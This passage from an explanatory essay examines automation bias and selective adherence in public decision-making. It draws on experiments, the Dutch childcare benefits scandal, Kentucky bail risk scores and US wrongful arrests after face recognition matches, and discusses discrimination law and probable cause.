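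The same experiment did find people following wrong AI advice. In the easier rounds, where the aircraft's features were visible enough to check, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the public switched to a wrong AI answer 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. (Their main figures, 9.0% and 3.9%, also count rounds in which the AI was right.) They suggest that the cadets' training may explain the difference. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

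Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure probably exaggerates people's distrust. Judging by the number of rounds used to calculate it, it seems to include rounds in which people already had the right answer and so had nothing to change when the AI agreed.

In other experiments, experts gave AI less weight than they should have. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish primary care doctors to judge cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after seeing a test result. Some doctors believed the result came from an AI, and others believed it came from a dipstick, the quick urine test they commonly use. The two were equally accurate, but doctors revised their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored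 it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and did no better on average with them than without.

People can give an AI's output too little weight and still check less because of it. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants responded too little to AI predictions but also put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high. An official could similarly skim a file because the software shows high confidence in its answer, and then rely too much on their own quick reading.

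### Two ways to measure automation bias

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Some compared wrong advice with right advice or no advice, to test whether wrong advice lowers accuracy. Others compared AI advice with the same advice from another source, to test whether people defer to AI in particular.

A single experiment can find strong over-reliance by the first measure and none by the second. In an invented example, a benefits office divides 400 officials into four groups of 100 and gives them all the same claim, which they should approve.

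| What the officials see | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Right advice, labelled as an AI's | 95 |
| No advice | 85 |
| Wrong advice, labelled as an AI's | 55 |
| Wrong advice, labelled as a colleague's | 55 |

Wrong AI advice leads to 30 fewer correct decisions per 100 than no advice. It leads to 40 fewer than right AI advice, the comparison used in the Pakistani trial, but ten of those are due to the officials missing out on helpful advice rather than to the error. It leads to the same number of correct decisions as the same wrong advice from a colleague. A researcher who had only the bottom two rows might report that there was no automation bias, although the AI's error had misled 30 officials in every 100.

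Under the usual definition, people can show automation bias even if they would trust a human colleague just as much as the machine. By this definition, the officials in the third row show automation bias if the claim file contained enough to correct the advice and they had time to read it. According to the last row, they would have made the same mistake with a human adviser, so the automation itself may not have misled them.

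The effect on accuracy is usually the more relevant measure for judging whether a decision is lawful, since an official who overlooks the employer's letter makes the same error whether the wrong score came from software or a colleague. The comparison with a colleague is more useful to a department deciding whether to replace human advisers with software, or to a legislature deciding whether AI needs its own rules. If labelling advice as AI or human makes no difference, a rule requiring officials to look at the evidence before accepting anyone's recommendation might work as well as one written for AI.

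Neither measure can explain an individual official's decision. In the table, 45 officials decide wrongly after wrong AI advice, but about 15 of them would probably have done so without any advice. A claimant refused by one of the 45 cannot tell from these averages whether the advice caused the refusal.

The experiments also differ in when people saw the advice. The pathologists and the cadets first gave their own answers, so the researchers could see when they abandoned a correct judgement, which is close to strong automation bias. This design cannot detect a failure to look at the evidence, because everyone has already looked. The annotators saw the supposed AI's answer with the table, and the Pakistani physicians could consult ChatGPT before making up their minds. Most officials are probably in the annotators' position, seeing the risk score on the screen before they open the file.

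### How far paid tasks resemble casework

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks suited to their jobs. The evidence for bias was much weaker in the studies that found it among experts doing realistic tasks. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

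Low stakes may partly explain why participants in these experiments followed flawed AI advice. Beck and colleagues' annotators earned £1.95 for the task, and the cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of a course. The Greek teachers earned a €0.50 donation to charity, and no student received the unfair mark. But low stakes cannot be the whole explanation. A bonus did not make the annotators more accurate, and the physicians in Pakistan were experts doing a version of their own job when flawed advice lowered their scores. Researchers have also tested civil servants and judges, whose work is closer to the benefits official's.

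Errors are also far more common in these experiments than in most software an office would keep using. The supposed AI was wrong on four of the seven scored tables in the annotation task, three of the six cases for half the physicians, and 12 of the last 40 mammograms. If people check less as failures become rarer, an official who has seen several hundred correct scores may miss a larger share of errors than these participants did. Other differences help the official, who may be able to telephone the employer, ask a colleague or return to the claim the next day, whereas the cadets had only a few seconds to respond to a picture of an aircraft.

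For these reasons, nobody should apply a percentage from one of these experiments to a government department. But the experiments do show that wrong advice can change the answers of trained people who have the means to check it. This makes automation bias a plausible explanation when an official signs something that the file contradicts, though another explanation may be better in a given case.

Evidence from real work is scarcer and harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real medical consultations, where researchers looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors without it, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. They call this compelling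 evidence against direct adoption. The result is reassuring, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. And because the researchers compared whole sets of notes, they could easily have missed a handful of wrong suggestions that doctors accepted.

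## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the tests on civil servants

Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare benefit claims for officials to check by hand. The authority also wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, in a scandal that brought down the government in January 2021. The setting resembles the imaginary benefits office with its risk scores, except that the Dutch officials never saw the score. This makes automation bias harder to find here than the case's reputation suggests.

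### How the model selected claims

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for families with high incomes to 96% for some with low incomes. It pays in advance, often before anyone has checked the claim, and settles the final amount later. From 2011 the tax authority focused increasingly on fraud, partly for political reasons. The pressure to do so grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

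Staff built the model in 2013 from examples of correct and incorrect applications. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes how it worked. The resulting scorecard assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider. Every month the model gave each new or changed application a score between 0 and 1, and the 100 highest-scoring applications went to officials. The tax authority also told investigators that officials in principle reviewed every application that scored above 0.8.

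Most applications scored far below that. The average score was 0.05, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter in which the responsible minister explained the model to parliament. The letter adds that staff retrained the model on new examples, including claims that officials had reviewed because the model had selected them. If officials had been too strict with a certain kind of family, the model could therefore have learned to select more families like it.

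One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, alone or alongside another. Not having it raised the score, though the tax authority's benefits director said it could not produce a high score alone. Staff had included the indicator because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in their experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes on the forms. A deputy ombudsman questioned it in 2013 and, after hearing the tax authority's explanation, said the selection rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The indicator stayed in the childcare model until October 2018, when staff removed it because it no longer helped predict errors.

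### What the officials knew

The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that officials who received a selected claim did not know why the model had chosen it or what its score was. They compared the application with the legal requirements and asked the parents for documents if something looked wrong. Meanwhile the tax authority held back the money, so new applicants sometimes waited several months for their first payment. Existing recipients kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase. The tax authority could wrongly change the benefit if parents did not send the documents or if it failed to record them properly.

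Officials did not see the score, so it could not pull their judgement towards a particular number, as the AI's estimates had pulled the pathologists'. But an official who knew that the software picked out risky claims could still have taken the selection itself as a warning, and had no way to find out whether there was a good reason for it. An official told that the main reason was a long distance between home and nursery, for example, could have asked whether the nursery was near a parent's workplace. In 2021 the tax authority tested a replacement on 500 housing benefit claims, this time telling officials why the system had selected each one.

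### What happened to families, and how much the model caused

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on the parliamentary inquiry, describes what happened to many families after the check. The tax authority could reclaim all the benefit already paid and stop future payments because of a missing signature or an incomplete payment of the parents' own contribution. The debt could easily reach tens of thousands of euros. Officials could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. If a parent with that label owed more than €3,000, the tax authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence, without checking, and refused to let them repay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some families lost their homes, and some parents became ill or divorced.

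The inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the injustice was unprecedented. It found that the policy left little or no room to consider a family's circumstances, and that for years parents had no chance of proving their innocence. The cabinet resigned the following month. It admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents who had a foreign nationality, whether or not they were also Dutch.

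Some of this harm came from the model, which delayed payments to the families it selected and exposed some of them to a check they would otherwise have escaped. But the rule that a small error forfeited the whole benefit did not depend on the model. An official who selected claims at random and applied the same rule would also have ruined families. The Ministerie van Financiën itself said that checks meant to prevent large repayments had instead caused them, and blamed the harshness of the system and the strict application of the law.

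The model also seems to have selected too few claims for review to account for most of the victims. If officials had received 100 childcare claims a month from April 2013 until the tax authority stopped using the model in November 2019, they would have reviewed about 8,000. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The comparison is rough, because the number of reviews depended on how many staff were available and not everyone who came forward had necessarily been wronged. But the tax authority used the model only before making provisional awards, and had other ways of finding suspects.

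In one investigation, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to retrieve data on all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The people who ran this search chose the nationality themselves. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports how strongly the different methods fell on people of foreign descent:

| Method | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
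|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Investigation of suspected organised fraud | 16.10 | not available |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Entry on the fraud blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

An odds ratio of 8.39 means that the odds of selection were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for everyone else. When a method selects few people, this means that the first group was about eight times as likely to be selected as the second. The largest disparity in the table comes from the organised-fraud investigations, which began with tips and human suspicion rather than with the model.

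These ratios do not show what caused the disparities. Single parents, families earning under €20,000 and people without Dutch nationality were among the groups that appeared more often than expected in the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare applications. The Ministry of Finance said this was partly because people on low incomes receive the largest benefits, but that it could not rule out bias in the model or its use.

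### Why the regulator found discrimination

In its 2020 report, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the tax authority had broken data protection law in three ways. It had kept records of Dutch citizens' other nationalities, used nationality in the risk model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. The regulator found the last two practices discriminatory as well. It dated the breach involving the model from March 2016 because it could find no earlier training records, although the tax authority said nationality had been an indicator since 2013.

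Its test for discrimination has four parts, all of which must be met:

1. The people compared are in sufficiently similar situations.
2. The public body treats them differently.
3. The difference puts one group at a disadvantage.
4. The difference has no reasonable and objective justification.

The model scored applicants for the same benefit differently depending on whether they had Dutch nationality, and those without it were more likely to be checked manually. The tax authority argued that nationality was relevant because some foreigners are not entitled to benefits. But entitlement depends on lawful residence, which many people without Dutch nationality have. The regulator pointed out that the model could instead have checked whether the applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or a holder of a valid residence permit. The justification failed because this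 option was less intrusive.

The regulator applied a stricter test to the search of all Ghanaian applicants and a similar search of 363 Bulgarians. It said that singling out one nationality is a suspect distinction and requires "very weighty reasons", which the tax authority did not have.

Amnesty International calls the use of the model racial profiling. The regulator did not accept that description under data protection law, because the tax authority had no data on race or ethnic origin and nationality did not reveal either in this context. Amnesty relies on human rights law, under which nationality can be one element of ethnicity. Both considered the treatment discriminatory, so they differ mostly on which law to apply and what to call the breach.

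The disadvantage was a greater chance of being checked, so the breach was complete before any official opened a file. The regulator therefore did not have to decide whether officials had trusted the model too much. It considered their role only to determine whether the EU rule on solely automated decisions applied. Because officials reviewed the selected claims, it concluded that the decisions were not solely automated and the rule did not apply.

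In November 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*, the regulator's policy usually limited fines to €1 million per breach, but it set the policy aside because this breach was so serious. A €3.7 million fine followed in April 2022, for a blacklist rather than the risk model. Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) says the list contained 270,000 people. The tax authority used it to record signs of possible fraud. It had no legal basis for doing so, and according to the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, the information was often wrong.

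### Whether officials deferred to the model

There is little evidence that officials deferred to the score. They did not know it, so they could not defer to it, and they had other reasons to be harsh. The tax authority applied the law in a way that punished small errors severely. The authority also had to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to pay for its anti-fraud methods, which gave it an incentive to reclaim as much as possible. Some officials were prejudiced, and referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

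The model's outputs may not have been wrong. A high score meant that an application resembled earlier ones that contained errors, so if the official then found a signature missing, the prediction was correct. The mistake was to treat a parent who forgot a signature as a fraudster, which is closer to using an accurate output for the wrong kind of decision than to accepting a wrong output.

The tax authority's files may hold better evidence. Officials also reviewed some claims chosen at random, so a researcher could compare how they handled a missing signature in those claims and in claims the model had selected. If officials knew which claims the model had selected and treated those more harshly, that would suggest that the selection had influenced them. Comparing how often they found errors in each group would not be enough, because the model was supposed to select claims with more errors.

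### Three experiments in the Netherlands

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested deference directly in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They ran three experiments between February 2020 and February 2021, with 2,854 participants in total. Kazim and Tomlinson describe the paper as the first on automation bias and selective adherence in public administration.

Participants in the first experiment imagined sitting on a school board and deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. They read a human resources officer's written evaluation of each teacher and a numerical prediction of the teacher's future performance that conflicted with other evidence they had. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The second experiment repeated this and added a test of selective adherence. The participants in the third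 were civil servants.

None of the three experiments found that people followed the algorithm more than the expert. In the first two, the difference was small and statistically insignificant. In the third, civil servants followed the algorithm less than the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the childcare benefits scandal, which had been widely reported shortly before. That is plausible, but the civil servants also had different jobs from the earlier participants, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the scandal.

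These results agree with the aircraft experiment in which the AI label made no significant difference, and neither settles how well people resist wrong advice. Kazim and Tomlinson think automation bias could still appear among officials who have used AI long enough to lose their initial scepticism. Pilots and doctors in the older studies were used to reliable automation, whereas many of the Dutch participants said they had little experience of what AI could do.

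To test selective adherence, the researchers varied one teacher's name. One group of participants saw three teachers with traditionally Dutch names. In the other group, the teacher with the lowest prediction had a traditionally Moroccan name. Participants were significantly more likely to follow the low prediction when the teacher's name was Moroccan. This prejudice did not differ significantly between predictions from an algorithm and those from an expert.

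The experiment with civil servants did not find the same pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may return as memories of the scandal fade. But civil servants may instead be less prone to the effect than other people. The second experiment alone is not enough to assume that an ordinary benefits office has the problem.

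Dutch police officers showed a related habit in *‘Just like I thought’*, a 2023 experiment with a mock predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. This is confirmation bias rather than evidence of ethnic prejudice. Officers who follow advice to do what they already wanted to do may not have been influenced by it at all. A fair system also cannot correct officers who ignore its advice whenever they disagree with it.

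### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Judges in Kentucky have made similar choices in real cases. They receive a risk score and a recommended bond condition for a defendant awaiting trial, and can depart from the recommendation. Kazim and Tomlinson report that in Alex Albright's study, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), judges were more likely to override the recommendation and impose a harsher condition for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. They cite a 2018 bail study by Bo Cowgill as further evidence that reliance on risk scores can vary with racial bias.

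Albright found two causes. Judges in counties with a larger white population were more receptive to the new practice, and individual judges were more likely to depart from the recommendation for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white one.

The two causes raise different legal problems. If judges in mostly white counties followed lenient recommendations and judges elsewhere ignored them, Black defendants would get harsher conditions across the state although every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. A defendant would then have to challenge the uneven way the state introduced the scores, which is harder than pointing to one judge's decisions. The second cause is closer to ordinary discrimination, because the same judge treats similar people differently. Even then, the judge may have known something about a defendant that was missing from the data, so a statistical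 difference does not prove that a particular decision was discriminatory.

In these cases the harm came from judges relying on the software too little. Encouraging people to override software more often to reduce automation bias could therefore make discrimination worse, if they override it mainly to the disadvantage of one group.

### How selective adherence becomes unlawful discrimination

An office can discriminate in this way even if its software is equally accurate for everyone and its officials defer to software no more than to colleagues. Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefits office receives 1,000 claims from people with Dutch names and 1,000 from people with Moroccan names, all entitled to the benefit. The software wrongly scores 50 claims in each group as "high" risk. Officials look harder for a mistake in the score when the name is Dutch.

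| | Dutch names | Moroccan names |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong "high" scores | 50 | 50 |
| Scores that officials correct | 35 | 20 |
| Wrong refusals | 15 | 30 |

Claimants with Moroccan names are twice as likely to lose money they are entitled to, yet an audit of the software would find the same error rate in both groups. An experiment that varied whether warnings were labelled as coming from software or from a colleague would find no automation bias either, if the officials would have corrected the same 55 warnings had they come from a colleague.

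This would probably meet all four parts of the regulator's test. The claimants had the same wrong score and were equally entitled. Officials checked some of them less carefully and refused more of them as a result, and a claimant's name doesn't justify either. It also might not help the office that nobody meant to discriminate. The UN Human Rights Committee's definition, which Amnesty International quotes, covers distinctions whose "purpose or effect" is to impair people's equal enjoyment of their rights.

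Discrimination through selective adherence would be much harder to prove than in the Dutch case, where investigators obtained scorecards that listed nationality as an indicator. Even there, the tax authority told the regulator in 2017 that nationality was not a selection criterion, and its benefits director admitted only in 2019 that its earlier answers had been wrong or incomplete. Selective adherence leaves no such indicator. A claimant sees only one refusal, and the official may sincerely believe that the claimant's name played no part. To detect the pattern, the office would have to record which scores officials override and compare the results between groups.

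Overrides can even make the office look more lawful than it is. A claimant might argue that officials fettered their discretion, which means applying a rule or recommendation mechanically where the law requires their own judgement. The office could answer that its officials used their own judgement, since they rejected 55 of the 100 wrong scores. That is true in this example, but they rejected wrong scores far more often for claimants with Dutch names.

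## Arrests after a mistaken face recognition match

People arrested for someone else's crime know at once that there has been a mistake, whereas a claimant refused benefits may never find out that software contributed to the decision. Several people wrongly arrested in the United States have sued, and their lawsuits show how a mistaken face recognition match can lead to an arrest.

Face recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person (the probe image) with a database of photographs and returns the faces most like it. These are real photographs, unlike the football match that a chatbot invented and West Midlands Police in England then cited. The error occurs when police mistake one of the people pictured for the offender.

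### From a blurry still to an arrest

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours in an overcrowded, dirty cell. They thought he had stolen several watches from a Shinola store in 2018. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a false face recognition match, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). ACLU lawyers represented Williams, so this is largely his side's account.

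Officers sent a blurry still from the store's surveillance video to the Michigan State Police, who ran a face recognition search. The search returned the photograph on Williams's expired driver's licence as a possible match.

A face search can return a gallery of candidates, and an examiner decides which of them, if any, to pass on as a lead. The absence of a photograph from the gallery can also be evidence against a match. Williams's licence had expired, so the database may also have held a newer photograph of him. If it did, and the search failed to return it, the examiner had a reason to doubt the match.

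Police then put Williams's photograph in a photo line-up and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor for Shinola, who picked him. The contractor had not been at the store on the day of the theft and knew the thief only from the same poor footage, so could not independently confirm the match.

Finally, a detective asked a magistrate for an arrest warrant. The ACLU says the application left out facts that would have shown the magistrate that neither the search nor the line-up was reliable. It also says Williams was plainly not the man in the video and was nowhere near the store at the time. The detective could have asked Williams where he had been that day before seeking the warrant.

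### Why a witness's choice adds little after a face search

The case against Williams rested on a face recognition match and a contractor's identification. The identification added much less evidence than it seemed to, and this would have been true even if the contractor had seen the thief in person.

Imagine a database of 10 million photographs, each of a different person, and software with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. This means that when the software compares two different people, it wrongly declares a match once in every 100,000 comparisons. A single search will then turn up about 100 innocent look-alikes:

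10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

If the thief is also in the database and the software finds him, the list has 101 names, and a person chosen from it at random has about a 1% chance of being the thief. If the thief is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent.

Police usually start with the best match, and if the probe image is clear, the real thief will probably rank above most of the look-alikes. The ranking is much less informative when the image is a blurry still. Police can also set a stricter threshold, which shortens the list but makes the search more likely to miss the offender. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) compares this trade-off with tests for infectious diseases, which are often set to allow more false alarms in order to miss fewer infected people. Medical professionals then examine the individual cases. This works well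 if the second check can tell a false alarm from a real infection, but a line-up is badly suited to telling a look-alike from the offender.

The software picks the suspect because he looks like the offender. In the line-up he appears among "fillers", people the police know to be innocent, who may look less like the offender than he does. A witness who remembers the offender's face fairly well may therefore choose him even if he is innocent. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls this "a rigged lineup".

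The table uses invented figures to compare 200 suspects the police found through a face search with 200 they found in some other way. Half of each group is guilty.

| How police found the suspects | Guilty suspects picked by a witness | Innocent suspects picked by a witness | Share of picked suspects who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other evidence, such as phone records | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 89% |
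| Face search | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 57% |

Before the line-up, each suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty. If the witness picks the suspect, that chance rises to 89% for a suspect found through phone records but only to 57% for one found through a face search. The face search figure is lower because the innocent suspects it finds look like the offender. Witnesses recognise guilty suspects equally well in both cases.

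More accurate software would shorten the list but would not remove this problem. At a false match rate of 1 in 10 million, a search of the same database would return about one innocent person on average. But that person might resemble the offender so closely that most witnesses would pick him, and police who had seen the software succeed many times might doubt it less.

Sometimes the only confirmation comes from an investigator who compares the two photographs. In the case of Kimberlee Williams (no known relation to Robert Williams), a bank's fraud investigator received an alert, based on face recognition, that suggested her as a suspect. He compared her arrest photographs with stills from the bank's cameras and told the police that this had "resulted in the identification of Williams", according to a letter from the ACLU (2026). An investigator in this position already knows the software's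 result and, like a witness, may be looking at an innocent person who resembles the one in the still.

It is less certain how much that knowledge changes a comparison of faces. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* argues that it influences the officers, but this is an advocacy piece and doesn't measure the effect. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells are a rough parallel. They moved towards the AI's figure even after making their own estimates, whereas an investigator who sees the match first has no earlier judgement to weigh against it.

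Evidence unrelated to the suspect's face is much more useful. An innocent look-alike is no more likely than anyone else to have left fingerprints at the store or to have had a phone nearby. Checking an alibi helps for the same reason.

### The settlement and Detroit's new rules

Robert Williams sued the detective, the city and the police chief in April 2021. He argued that the detective's omissions had misled the magistrate into issuing a warrant without probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. He also argued that the city had no policy on face recognition and had not trained officers in the technology's dangers. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the police department replied that general policies on technology, suspect identification and arrests had guided its officers at the time, and that it had since written a specific policy with three independent sign-offs.

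The two sides settled in June 2024. Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. The city did not admit liability, so the case established no legal defect in the arrest. It did produce detailed rules, which are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). Most steps in Williams's case would now break one of them:

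| What happened to Williams | Detroit's rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Police ran a search to solve a theft from a shop | Searches are only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasions |
| They used a blurry still | Examiners must reject images of unsuitable quality |
| The line-up included the photograph that the search had found | Line-ups may not include a photograph from a face search |
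| The person viewing the line-up had only watched the video | The witness must have seen the suspect in person |
| The detective sought a warrant after a match and a line-up | Police also need independent, reliable evidence |
| The magistrate did not learn why the match was doubtful | The search report, with its warnings, must accompany the warrant request |

Police also need independent evidence before they hold a line-up. The officer who runs it must not know which person is the suspect, and must show the photographs one at a time so that the witness cannot simply choose the closest likeness. Under the manual, officers should avoid filling the line-up with other look-alikes, because even someone who knew the suspect might then struggle to pick him out.

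Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead, and two commanding officers must approve any arrest that follows from it. These approvals may prevent fewer mistaken arrests than the requirement for independent evidence. Adding a second person did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight experiments, and five reviewers who look at the same two photographs can all make the same mistake. They are more likely to notice that the form lists no other evidence than that the match is wrong.

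The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. An officer who breaks the face recognition policy commits "major misconduct", and the stated penalty is dismissal.

### Known wrongful arrests

More than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition have been reported in the United States. The ACLU counts the arrest of Robert Dillon, a Florida man, as at least the fifteenth, according to Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest (2026)* (2026). Another Florida case has since come to light, involving a 38-year-old father whom Payne (2026) calls "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*.

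People arrested after a mistaken match can spend days or months in jail. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that Randal Reid, from Georgia, spent nearly a week in jail and that a Louisiana sheriff's office later agreed to pay him $200,000. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four young children. She spent six months in jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million.

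The available figures on wrongful arrests after skipped checks are probably too low, because a defendant may never learn that the police ran a face search. The ACLU of Georgia counts at least seven wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the software's match from a line-up, and says that in others an officer's visual comparison was the only confirmation. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* says that every wrongful arrest with this technology in Detroit resulted from a line-up based on a face recognition lead. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many arrests followed a face search and how many of those were correct.

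Detroit's settlement could produce better figures for one city. It requires the police to audit every arrest and arrest warrant that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and to record whether each was supported by independent evidence. The police must tell the prosecutor about any that were not.

### Contrary evidence in police hands

Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, alleges in his lawsuit that the police failed to look for evidence and withheld evidence in his favour from the court.

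Someone tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An employee of the Jacksonville sheriff ran grainy surveillance photographs through face recognition software, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked him from a line-up, and the police obtained a warrant. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and had never been to the city, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026).

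A McDonald's employee had also said that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*, the police did not tell the court this. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon says the police also left out results from licence-plate readers and differences between his features and the suspect's. These claims are still allegations.

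If an officer knew that the suspect was a regular customer and still trusted the match over that fact, this would look like strong automation bias. But the officer also had a witness who had picked Dillon, so he may have relied mainly on the witness and only indirectly on the software. Deliberately hiding the contrary evidence would be a different kind of wrong, because an officer who believes that a match is conclusive has no need to hide anything.

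The Pinellas County sheriff's office, a defendant in the lawsuit, provided the comparison and blames the way Jacksonville Beach police used it. In its response, the office says that a match alone can never justify an arrest and that the Jacksonville Beach department had agreed to send its officers for training, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*.

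A police officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested a man called Killinger after a face recognition match. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes a complaint in which Killinger's lawyers say that the officer took full responsibility in sworn testimony in January 2026, and accepted that such an arrest needed corroboration and that there had been none. This admission does not explain why he went ahead without it. He may have trusted the software, but he may also have been in a hurry or have decided early on that Killinger was guilty, and he might have made the same mistake after an anonymous tip.

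### Probable cause and reasonable mistakes

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable seizures, and an arrest is a seizure. To arrest someone, police need probable cause, which means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime. This is much less than the proof needed for a conviction. It also depends on what officers knew at the time, so they can lawfully arrest someone who turns out to be innocent.

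A match alone can fall short of probable cause because it is weak evidence. For example, someone who is one of 101 people on a list may have only a 1% chance of being the thief. But if the image is clear and the software is good, the best match might have a better than even chance of being the right person. Courts have avoided setting a percentage for probable cause, so that chance would not obviously be too low.

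*Plausible Cause*, an article in the Vanderbilt Law Review, offers a different reason for rejecting it. It argues that probable cause depends on explanation, not statistics. The police must be able to explain why the facts suggest wrongdoing, and a judge must be able to examine that explanation. An officer who knows only that a computer ranked a face first can describe how accurate the computer is, but not what this person did.

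Judge Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, took a similar position on 6 November 2026. Alain Vizcay Osorio had been arrested in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque, and had spent time in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, accusing him of relying on a face recognition match alone. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

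Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He invoked qualified immunity, which protects officials from many claims for damages unless the plaintiff shows a violation of clearly established law, and argued that Osorio had not shown one. Meredith refused to grant him immunity at this stage and found "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he had identified Osorio. The ruling decided only that the lawsuit could continue, so Osorio still has to prove his account.

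Porcha Woodruff lost a similar case in Detroit. After a carjacking, police ran gas station video through face recognition software and put a file photograph of Woodruff in a line-up, and the victim picked her. In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the lawsuit against the officer who prepared the warrant, as Michigan Public (2025) reports. Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and the officer had not been immediately aware of any evidence ruling her out as an accomplice. Her lawyer said that investigators should have kept digging, and planned to appeal.

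The main difference between the two cases is the line-up. Osorio says there was only a match, while the officer in Woodruff's case also had the victim's identification from a line-up. That identification may have added little, for the reasons in the table of invented suspects. But a reasonable officer might not realise this, and it is hard to call someone unreasonable for believing a victim. Detroit's settlement is stricter than this ruling because it forbids arrests based only on a match and a line-up.

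Under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Franks v. Delaware*, a defendant can also challenge a warrant if the officer who applied for it knowingly or recklessly made a false statement to the judge. Lower courts have extended this to omissions, according to Recording Law. An omission counts only if the judge would have lacked probable cause had the officer included the missing facts.

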